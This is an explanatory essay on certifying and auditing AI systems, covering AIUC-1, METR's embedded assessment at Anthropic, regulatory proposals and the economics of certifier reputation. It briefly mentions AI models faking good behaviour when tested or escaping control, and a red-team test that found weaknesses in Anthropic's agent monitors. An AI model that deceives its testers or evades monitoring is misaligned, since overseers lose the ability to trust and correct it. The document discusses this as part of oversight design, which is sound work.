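Suppose a system reads adults' chest X-rays. If it reads 3,000 randomly chosen X-rays without a dangerous mistake, the testers can be fairly sure that such mistakes occur less than about once in 1,000 cases. The result would mean little for children's X-rays, because the sample contained none. This kind of testing therefore suits a product with one well-defined job much better than a general-purpose chatbot, whose users may ask it for anything.

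### AIUC-1 and the accountants' joint offering

AI agents work with little supervision on tasks such as answering customers or writing code, so they too are hard to test against a fixed list of uses. In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced a joint offering for AI agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC).

The accountant's part is a SOC 2 examination, which compares a company's controls over its information systems with the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the AICPA opened a consultation the same month on revising these criteria. A customer might learn from a SOC 2 report whether a supplier restricts access to its data, but not how the supplier's agent behaves when somebody tries to trick it.

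AIUC-1, the start-up's own standard, adds tests of the agent itself. It covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. Sensiba, an accounting firm that has joined the scheme, says an auditor reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs, and testers then try thousands of hostile prompts on it before AIUC issues a certificate. Schellman, Desai's firm, says the test scenarios come from real incidents and the testing is quarterly. Companies with certificates include Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers.

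Quarterly retests are better than a certificate for a single version, but an agent could still run for up to three months after a change before anyone tests it again. If 3,000 test prompts fail to break the agent, the testers have good evidence about attacks of that kind, but a real attacker does not choose prompts at random and will keep looking for one that works.

AIUC also does several jobs that separate organisations do for a toaster. It runs the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and accredits the auditors. It offers insurance for AI agents too, and insurers also backed Merrill's laboratory. AIUC has a strong reason to test strictly if it bears part of the loss when a certified agent fails, but a much weaker one if other insurers carry the risk and it earns its money from certificates and commissions.

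A buyer may infer from a current certificate that the agent met AIUC's criteria in a recent round of attacks and that an auditor looked at its code and logs. The certificate does not show that the agent will resist a new kind of attack, or that its underlying model is safe in other products. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners describe their offering as a comprehensive, independent review of "business risk". Business risk is mainly risk to the companies that sell or use the agent, so buyers should check how much weight the assessors gave to harm to other people.

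### Catastrophic risk from frontier models

None of these marks shows that a frontier model is safe from catastrophic misuse or loss of control. UL's first certificates went to an energy system and a building platform, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI. AIUC-1 comes closest, since its topics include catastrophic risk and cyber misuse, and testers could check whether a certified agent refuses a dangerous request. But the certificate applies only to one company's agent and its safeguards, so someone it refuses could try another product built on the same model. Real incidents also provide little evidence about kinds of catastrophe that have never happened.

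The certifiers can reply that they never promised so much. Slone says that UL's role is to assess a specific product in a specific context, not to declare AI "safe" in a broad sense. Most people encounter AI in specific products, where an unfair rejection or a failed cooling system does harm. A certifier can reduce that harm without solving catastrophic risk. The certifiers can also expect their criteria to grow. Merrill's laboratory began with insulation and was certifying aircraft within thirty years. UL now plans to build services for AI processes and systems on UL 3115, and AIUC updates its standard every quarter.

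Slone describes the scope fairly, but UL sells the service as "AI safety certification", and its chief executive, Jennifer Scanlon, called independent safety certification "essential to public trust" when the company announced the first certificates. A shopper who sees the mark will probably never read the interview. The comparison with aircraft is also weaker than it looks, because UL moved into new fields by finding things its engineers could burn, overload or break into, and a firm that assesses AI from documents has not yet found the equivalent for a frontier model. To learn whether such a model is dangerous, a testing house or accounting firm would have to hire people who run experiments on frontier models, or work with an organisation that already employs them.

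## The case for specialist evaluators and for public supervision

Some people would choose researchers who run experiments on frontier models over more famous assessors, because they think an assessor's skill and its access to the developer's systems matter more than how well known it is. Others care most about whom the assessor answers to, and want a public authority to appoint, license or oversee it. Many people hold both views.

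### What a frontier AI audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest plan for specialist auditing. It calls for outside experts to verify a developer's safety and security claims, and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards, using information the public can't see. Some of the paper's more than forty authors work for organisations that could carry out or sell such audits, including METR, AIUC and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in the market growing.

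The auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as help with a cyberattack; unintended behaviour, including a model escaping control; theft of models and data, or tampering with them; and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The plan leaves out broad social changes, such as the loss of skills as people hand more work to machines.

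The certificates in the previous section mostly apply to one product or one management system. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit can be right about the part it covered and still mislead people about the rest. They call this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor may correctly find that a company's public chatbot is well guarded, while the company's own staff may be using a more capable version with fewer restrictions. The company may also connect the chatbot to a new tool a week after the audit, or store the model so carelessly that a thief could copy it and run it without safeguards.

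Auditors would therefore look at the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. The hardware matters because training a large model takes a great deal of computing power. If the company can't explain how it used some of its computing power, it may have trained a model it hasn't mentioned.

### Four levels of assurance

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit.

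| Level | What the auditors get | What a reader could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; tests on several versions of one system; some internal documents | The auditors found no glaring problem in that system | The company's account of itself, which the auditors largely take on trust |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; partial access to the models' inner workings; decision records and staff interviews | In the areas examined, the company did what it said it did | Anything outside the sample, and deliberate concealment |
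| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; continuous monitoring | The company has probably not hidden a major training run or cut serious corners | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Permanent access; tamper-evident records; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company is keeping to its commitments even if it has tried to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of yet |

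An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A more skilled tester, or the same one with three more weeks, might have found some. At AAL-2, the auditors repeat a sample of the developer's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one the public uses. They could catch a developer that ran five tests and published only the best result, which an AAL-1 auditor would probably miss.

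An assurance level such as AAL-3 describes how sure the auditors are of their conclusion, so a company could receive a high level on a report that finds its safeguards terrible. Because customers might easily mistake the level for a grade, the auditors' conclusion would have to appear beside it. That conclusion should also lapse when the company makes a material change to what the auditors examined.

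Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the main duties in California's and New York's laws, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, because auditors lacked the technology to prove that a company had shown them everything.

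### METR inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the closest thing to such an audit so far. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what frontier models can do and reviews developers' arguments about risk. It began as a team within the Alignment Research Center and became independent in December 2023.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

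Under Anthropic's published criteria, evaluators should have expertise in assessing frontier models and in how such assessments go wrong, for example when a model fakes good behaviour because it is being trained or tested. They should also be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. An evaluator can meet both criteria without being famous. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's role raises questions about payment, which a later section discusses.

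On 5 November, METR published its first high-access assessment, which examined the speed of Anthropic's research. That speed matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

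This assessment resembles an AAL-2 audit in length and access, but it covered only one question about the company. An AAL-2 audit would also cover safeguards, security and how the company decides to release a model.

The access did reveal a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and adding that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but readers without the private version could not tell how close the estimate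 was to two.

### How an unknown evaluator can earn trust

Underwriters Laboratories was also unknown at first, but insurers could compare its judgements with their fire claims. An AI evaluator needs some other way to show that it is competent and honest, since the catastrophes it looks for have not happened.

Specialist evaluators would help readers judge their conclusions by publishing their methods and the limits of those methods. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did so well that the tasks could not measure the limits of its abilities. METR admitted this and explained what other evidence it had used to judge that the model probably couldn't fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Its account lets readers see how much of the conclusion came from testing and how much from judgement. Other experts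 may still be unable to repeat the test. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out in remarks reported by EconoTimes that reproducing a result can require access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model.

Publishing adverse findings is more persuasive still, and METR has criticised its host several times:

- In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR published its original review and an updated one, with a list of the differences, so readers could see what had changed after the company responded.
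- In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", meaning that a model might pursue goals its developer did not intend.
- In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

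These findings are good evidence that METR doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. They are weaker evidence that METR would stand up to the company when a lot of money was at stake, because both autumn reviews agreed with Anthropic that the immediate risk was low. Criticism of an argument may embarrass a developer, but a conclusion that it should withdraw its best-selling model would do far more damage, and METR has not yet had to publish a finding like that.

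A third source of trust is a record that people can check. METR's *Updates* lists its reviews since 2023, including work on OpenAI's models. In 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Later that year, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, ran a similar three-week test at OpenAI. METR also reported two security incidents of its own, one involving the theft of a key to publicly available models. If a model later does something that METR called unlikely, anyone can look up the review.

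METR also attaches a redaction statement to its recent reports, so readers know whether the developer removed anything important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that it notes every redaction that was important to its conclusions. Readers can use these statements to compare engagements. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, which relied entirely on the company's own risk report, but according to Jurkovic and colleagues it removed nothing. Anthropic gave up the veto under the newer terms, but it removed a good deal of material.

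### Hidden evidence and dependence on the developer

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and could not discuss.

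The chair of a British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that Anthropic could share the report with Parliament and still keep it from competitors, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. For now, an outsider who wants to rely on METR's figure must trust METR, just as a shopper must trust UL.

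Some critics think it would be a mistake to trust METR. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, isn't really independent, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR itself has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the conflict-of-interest rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from this work.

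The shortage of staff may be the easiest of these problems to fix. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year's work for one person. At that rate, one study a year for each of the four kinds of risk at each of the accord's six companies would take about thirteen people. The work would need more people than that, since a whole category of risk is a bigger subject than the speed of research. But even fifty is possible, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

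Finding fifty people with the skills and no ties to the industry will be harder. Many experts own shares in AI companies, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and that the company's recent employees could do narrow technical jobs but not lead the audit. They also propose training university researchers as auditors.

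The public may never learn the name of a specialist evaluator, so one option is for a well-known accounting firm to lead the audit and hire specialists to run the experiments. This could combine a trusted name with a competent test, but the firm could also end up signing work it doesn't understand. The paper warns that a lead auditor could act as a front for a subcontractor that does all the real work, and suggests making lead auditors sign their findings personally.

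More staff and a famous partner would not give METR any authority over Anthropic. Anthropic compares METR's role with that of bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise, but bank examiners work for a regulator and the bank can't remove them.

### The FINRA model

People who favour public supervision want AI assessors to have similar backing, but their proposals vary widely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes several, including a single body that tests models, a government office that approves them before release, and private assessors that certify models against set requirements.

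In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body of the first kind. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that his essay called for a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release.

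FINRA is a private nonprofit that regulates American stockbrokers. Most firms that sell shares and bonds to the public must belong to it and pay its fees. It writes rules, sets the exams brokers must pass, inspects firms, and can fine them or expel them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules. Investors can look up a broker's disciplinary record for free.

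A body like this could suit AI because it can pay more than the government does and change its tests without waiting for a new law. If it were the only assessor, AI companies also couldn't look for a more lenient one. But much of FINRA's power comes from the law. A broker that FINRA expels usually can't go on dealing with the public, and the Commission can step in if FINRA is too lenient with its members. An industry body that AI companies were free to leave would have neither that power nor that oversight, even if it were organised like FINRA.

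### CAISI and the federal proposals

The US government already tests some frontier models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let its staff test major new models before and after release. Under these agreements, government scientists can examine a model and warn its developer, but they can't stop its release. The agreements also aren't a form of certification, because CAISI doesn't award a mark that customers could look for.

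The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft from June, would establish CAISI by statute and have it evaluate American and foreign AI systems. Private companies or nonprofits, called independent verification organisations, would need a licence to audit frontier developers. They would check whether a developer was obeying the law, and whether its safety framework and its handling of risks were good enough. CAISI would analyse their reports and might find that one auditor was much more lenient than the rest.

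The draft defines an acceptable level of risk mitigation as one that ensures a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. An auditor applying this definition might have to weigh a model's promise in medicine against a small chance that it will help somebody kill thousands of people. Neither skill at testing models nor long experience of auditing accounts qualifies anyone to make that choice for the public. An elected legislature could set the limit on risk and leave the auditor to check whether the company had stayed within it.

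Another proposal in the House of Representatives, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would require frontier developers to host embedded evaluators. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports it. Such a law could address part of Gyges's complaint, because a developer could no longer end the arrangement whenever it liked. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

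### State laws on audits and auditors

Illinois has gone further than Congress. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The law also sets rules on auditor access, record keeping and publishing results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. California's SB 53, by contrast, only requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, so a developer could answer that it uses none.

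A requirement to hire an auditor does little good if the auditor is incompetent, and other states have started by addressing auditors' competence. California's AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. A companion law, SB 813, requires a state agency to convene working groups to write standards for independent verification organisations. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to study how the state could license these organisations, and Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027. The Coalition advised lawmakers on some of these measures and supports them.

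Together these laws would fill some of the gaps that the White House accord leaves. A customer could use a register to confirm that an auditor has met the conditions for registration, but registration isn't accreditation, and somebody still has to check whether the auditor's tests work. The state laws may also not last, because Obernolte and Trahan's draft has a section on bringing state laws about AI model development under federal control.

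### Britain's roadmap

Britain approached the same problem more slowly. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. Third-party firms were a fairly small part of that market. The government chose to begin with the assessors as a profession, including their skills and a code of ethics, rather than ask the national accreditation body to start approving the firms.

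An accreditor needs an agreed standard to check a firm against, and standards for AI assurance were still immature. If a government accredited AI auditors before anyone knew which tests worked, it would give official approval to methods that might be worthless, and the public would probably trust those methods more. But while governments wait, buyers have little help in telling good assessors from bad ones.

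The roadmap also shows how a supervisor's aims can conflict. It expresses the hope that the market could grow to more than £18.8 billion by 2035, nearly nineteen times its 2024 size. A government that wants an industry to grow that fast may hesitate to announce that some of its firms do poor work.

### What assessors need from the law

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than it protects people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

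Miranda Bogen, who directs the Center's AI governance lab, told Rubio-Licht that assessors also need measurement standards, so that two assessors who test the same model get comparable results. They need a way to tell the relevant people outside the company when a model fails a check. She said the company must also have a duty to fix the problems assessors find, and the law must make clear who is responsible for what.

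The present arrangements meet few of these conditions. METR can publish an adverse finding, but Anthropic decides what to do about it. Under the White House accord, a committee of the company's board is supposed to make sure the company acts. Even a specialist with excellent access cannot force a developer to repair a dangerous model or keep it off the market. Only a law could do that, which is probably the best argument for public supervision.

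### Political pressure and scarce expertise

The main argument against public supervision is that governments have their own interests and enemies. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, as part of a turn towards promoting American AI. Another administration may reverse this. Britain's roadmap dates from the government of Keir Starmer, which left office in 2026, so its successor may have other plans. Governments also buy AI, including for their armed forces, and an official may be reluctant to fail a model that the defence ministry wants. If voters come to see a public certifier as belonging to one party, its approval may reassure only that party's supporters.

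Public bodies also struggle to hire. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can build and keep enough expertise to audit frontier AI themselves, or adapt quickly enough as models change. An under-resourced agency could end up only reading and approving the developer's own test results, which would give government endorsement to a self-assessment.

The paper proposes that private organisations do the audits and a public body supervise them. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that Congress created after the collapse of the energy company Enron. The board inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can punish those that do poor work. An AI version could pay better than the government and withdraw an auditor's accreditation, while the government kept the final say over the body's standards. It could also repeat some audits with a second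 team to check whether the results agreed. The paper would limit political control by having several governments appoint and remove members of the body's board, and limit capture by giving many of the seats to people from outside both AI and auditing.

Such a board would need far fewer experts than a government that did all the audits itself, but it would still need some who could tell a good experiment from a bad one. It would also need new laws, possibly in several countries, and the accord's six companies have promised to hire their auditors by the end of December 2026.

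## Whether fear of losing its good name keeps a certifier honest

Until a board like that exists, the main thing that could stop an auditor from approving a dangerous developer is the damage to its reputation if people found out. The case for established testing houses and audit firms relies on this, because the oldest firms have the most to lose. Economists have studied the argument for more than forty years, and the records of several well-known marks show how well it has held up.

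### What a pass should tell a reader

As the first section showed, a certificate is good evidence of safety only if the certifier refuses most unsafe systems. Suppose 800 of 1,000 AI systems are safe, and two certifiers each pass 95 per cent of the safe ones. If the careful certifier passes 20 per cent of the unsafe systems, 95 per cent of its certificates go to safe systems (760 out of 800). If the careless one passes 80 per cent of the unsafe systems, the figure is about 83 per cent (760 out of 920).

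The careful certifier refuses 200 systems and the careless one refuses 80. Readers could use those numbers to help judge the certifiers, but certifiers usually announce only the systems that pass.

The example also assumes that every developer applies, but in practice developers choose whether to. A weak mark appeals most to those who couldn't earn a better one, which economists call adverse selection. Suppose the developers of 60 per cent of the unsafe systems apply to the careless certifier, but the developers of only 30 per cent of the safe ones do. It then certifies 228 safe systems and 96 unsafe ones. A certified system is about 70 per cent likely to be safe, which makes it less likely to be safe than a system picked at random.

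### A good name as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, considered a firm whose promises no court enforces and whose managers don't value honesty for its own sake. They concluded that such a firm would keep its promises only if cheating cost it more in future profit than it gained immediately. Its good name then works like a deposit that it forfeits by cheating. The firm therefore has to charge more than its costs, because if it makes no profit on its customers, it loses nothing when they leave.

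A certifier cheats by passing a client it should refuse. Its gain, b, needn't be a bribe. It may be the client's future fees, or the money saved by skimping on a test. Let m be the yearly profit the certifier would lose for good if the public found out, q the chance that this happens, and k the number of years it takes. The discount factor, d, is what a pound of profit next year is worth to the certifier today. A certifier that cares only about money stays honest if

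b ≤ q × dᵏ × m / (1 − d)

The last part, m / (1 − d), is the value of losing m every year from the moment of exposure. The certifier discounts that loss if it is years away (dᵏ) or may never come (q). If m is 10 and d is 0.9, the good name is worth 100. Suppose passing a bad client would bring in 8.

| Chance of exposure | Delay | Most the certifier would give up to stay honest | Does it refuse the bad client? |
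|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 year | 45 | Yes |
| 50% | 5 years | 29.5 | Yes |
| 10% | 1 year | 9 | Yes, barely |
| 10% | 5 years | 5.9 | No |

The certifier and its reputation are the same in every row. Whether it is honest depends on how likely dishonesty is to be exposed, and how quickly.

*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980; revised version published 1983) calculates how much a firm must earn above its costs to resist "milking" its reputation, which means cutting quality and relying on its good name until buyers notice. That amount is the interest rate multiplied by what the firm would save by cutting quality. Suppose a proper audit costs $500,000, a token one costs $100,000, and interest is 5 per cent over the time between audits. If clients always discover a token audit before the next one, the auditor needs to earn $20,000 above its costs. If they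 discover only one token audit in ten, it needs $200,000. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of a quality that buyers may fail to detect even after the purchase.

So a cheap audit is a bad sign, because a developer that hires the lowest bidder may leave the auditor with no profit worth protecting. One remedy in Shapiro's model is to raise the minimum standard. If the law made even a token audit cost $300,000 to carry out, cheating would save less, and the auditor would need only $100,000 above its costs to stay honest. But clients who wanted only a cheap, limited check could no longer buy one.

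### Harms that are rare, late or hard to trace

A careless certificate for an unsafe AI system damages the certifier's reputation only if the system does visible harm, investigators trace the harm to that system, and the public connects it with the certificate. If the chances of these steps are 20, 50 and 50 per cent, the chance of exposure is only 5 per cent. In the example above, the certifier would then give up no more than 4.5 to stay honest, even if exposure took just a year.

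Some AI failures are common and obvious. If a certified customer-service agent keeps promising refunds that the company doesn't owe, the company will notice within days and complain to the certifier. Unfair hiring software may do harm every day, but a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection and can't tell whether it was part of a pattern. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may take years to show. A model might never help anyone make a biological weapon, so a certifier that hardly tested for that danger could keep its good name for decades. Even after a disaster, the certifier may be able to say truthfully that the developer had changed the model since the test, or that the danger was outside the scope of the test.

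Even a careful certifier will pass some unsafe systems. If the public blames it as harshly as it would a careless one, the certifier has little reason to pay for better tests. Concern for its reputation encourages care only when outsiders can tell whether a mistake came from bad luck or poor testing, which is a good argument for publishing methods, as METR does.

It is hard to say whether a famous certifier has more at stake than a new one. A big firm can lose everything, as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen did after Enron. But shops might still want a UL mark on their kettles after a scandal over UL's AI work, and only the profit UL would lose counts towards the bond that is meant to keep it honest. A start-up that certifies only AI could lose its whole business, though it may care less about profits ten years away because it doesn't expect to last that long. Klein and Leffler also point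 out that when buyers can't tell which firm made a product, the whole industry suffers for one firm's bad work. The separate companies that share the TÜV name have this problem, since each would bear only part of the damage from its own carelessness.

Real certifiers are probably more honest than this model implies, because many of their staff care about getting the answer right. Klein and Leffler left out such motives to isolate the effect of financial incentives.

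### How little an honest certifier may reveal

A certifier can also be honest and still tell the public very little. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier with no competitors that learns a product's quality and chooses how much to reveal. Under a range of conditions, this certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

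*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) describes an extreme case in which the certifier tests nothing. Suppose buyers would pay between 0 and 100 for a product if they knew how good it was, and 50 for one of average quality. The certifier offers its mark to anyone for just under 50. Buyers assume that a product without the mark is worthless, so almost every seller pays. Marked products sell for 50, and nearly all of that goes to the certifier. Buyers have learned nothing about the products, even though nobody has lied.

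Something similar could happen under the White House accord. If all six companies name an auditor by the end of December, a company without one would look reckless, and auditors could charge a lot to prevent that. But because all six would have an auditor, the public couldn't use that to tell them apart.

Celik and Strausz also distinguish between two kinds of information a certifier can reveal, what the seller already knows and what is new even to the seller. The owner of a used car who pays for an inspection shows some confidence in the car, while an exact measurement of the tyres may surprise even the owner. Celik and Strausz prove that a monopoly certifier will reveal everything sellers already know but will tend to hold back on new measurements. A revealing test is worth most to sellers who expect to do well on it. If the certifier offers one cheaply to weaker sellers, stronger sellers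 will want that deal too, and the certifier has to lower the price of their more expensive deal to keep them on it.

This matters for AI because developers often don't know what their own models can do. UL's document review of AI products probably reveals mostly what the maker already knew. Finding out whether a model can help a novice make a weapon requires an experiment, and a profit-seeking monopoly would undersupply the kind of information that experiment produces.

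How much detail a certifier reports matters too. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers decide what information to provide. According to *Coarse Grades*, an economics paper, certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories usually keep exact test results confidential. On American appliances, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a fridge met a standard, while the EnergyGuide label, which is compulsory on large appliances, shows its energy use and expected running cost.

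Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn. But competition also reduces the profits that make a good name worth protecting, and in models of rating agencies it lets clients choose the agency that gives them the best rating. Having more certifiers might therefore make public reports more detailed but less trustworthy.

### TRUSTe and the BBB privacy seal

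In the 2000s many websites displayed privacy seals to reassure visitors who were about to enter an email address or credit card number. TRUSTe's was the best known, and Microsoft and eBay used it. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, had endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared about half a million popular websites with and without the seals. His data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. Its software entered a new email address in every web form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs sites offered and scanned for spyware.

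| Websites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBB privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, so seeing the seal should have made an informed visitor more suspicious. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to be untrustworthy.

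TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that on average 12 per cent of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. But a certifier can turn away 12 per cent of applicants and still pass most of the bad ones. TRUSTe's stronger defence is that SiteAdvisor measured something else. A site could send people hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, which were mainly about disclosing how it used their data. Edelman answers that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Both may be right, in which case the seal was accurate within its scope but still misled people.

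TRUSTe ran little risk of exposing its own mistakes. It relied heavily on sites' self-assessments and on complaints from users, and Edelman found a report of only two revocations in ten years. TRUSTe concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. In 2004 it investigated and cleared a company called Gratis Internet. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users.

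Edelman also explains how a weak seal can survive. If the first members are good and the public learns slowly, later members can benefit from the reputation of the early ones. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy. Untrustworthy sites made up 1.8 per cent of 1,467 by January 2000 and 3.4 per cent of 1,554 by January 2006. The trend is approximate because he had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, but it closely resembles the milking that Shapiro described.

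The competing privacy seal came from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau, which handles complaints against American businesses. An applicant had to belong to its local bureau, have a satisfactory record on complaints, and pass a detailed review. Only three of its 287 sites in the study were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected from the general rate. The difference could be luck, and Edelman's regressions don't find a statistically significant benefit. The detailed review also caused a backlog. BBBOnLine had issued 631 certificates when he wrote his draft, and it later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. Websites chose which seal to buy, and many more chose the easier one.

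### What exposure cost TRUSTe

In November 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of failing to carry out more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013. It also said that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became for-profit in 2008. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing (*Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, Los Angeles Times, 2014). It said that the missed reviews were less than 10 per cent of those due and involved clients on multi-year contracts (*FTC Penalizes TRUSTe*, 2014).

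TRUSTe paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review, when an annual review was part of the certification its clients displayed to the public. Edelman gives its top fee as $7,999 a year. The case became public eight years after the first missed reviews. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, a loss eight years away counts for less than half its value, so the threat would have been weak even if TRUSTe had been certain it would be caught. The order that the FTC (2015) made final the following March probably does more to keep it honest, because it forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent how it certifies, and a breach could bring further penalties.

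The TRUSTe name also survived. In March 2024 the company, now called TrustArc, launched the "TRUSTe Responsible AI Certification", which draws on the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 (TrustArc, 2024). TrustArc promises clients an annual review. Ten years after the FTC penalised the company for misleading the public about its checks, it still thought the TRUSTe name worth putting on a certificate for AI. The scandal may nonetheless have lost it customers, and the new certificate may be much better than the old seal.

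### The covert test of Energy Star

Energy Star, the American government's label for products that save energy, is an example of a certifier that isn't out for profit. For *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, set up four fake manufacturers and submitted 20 products that didn't exist. Energy Star certified 15, rejected two, and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended.

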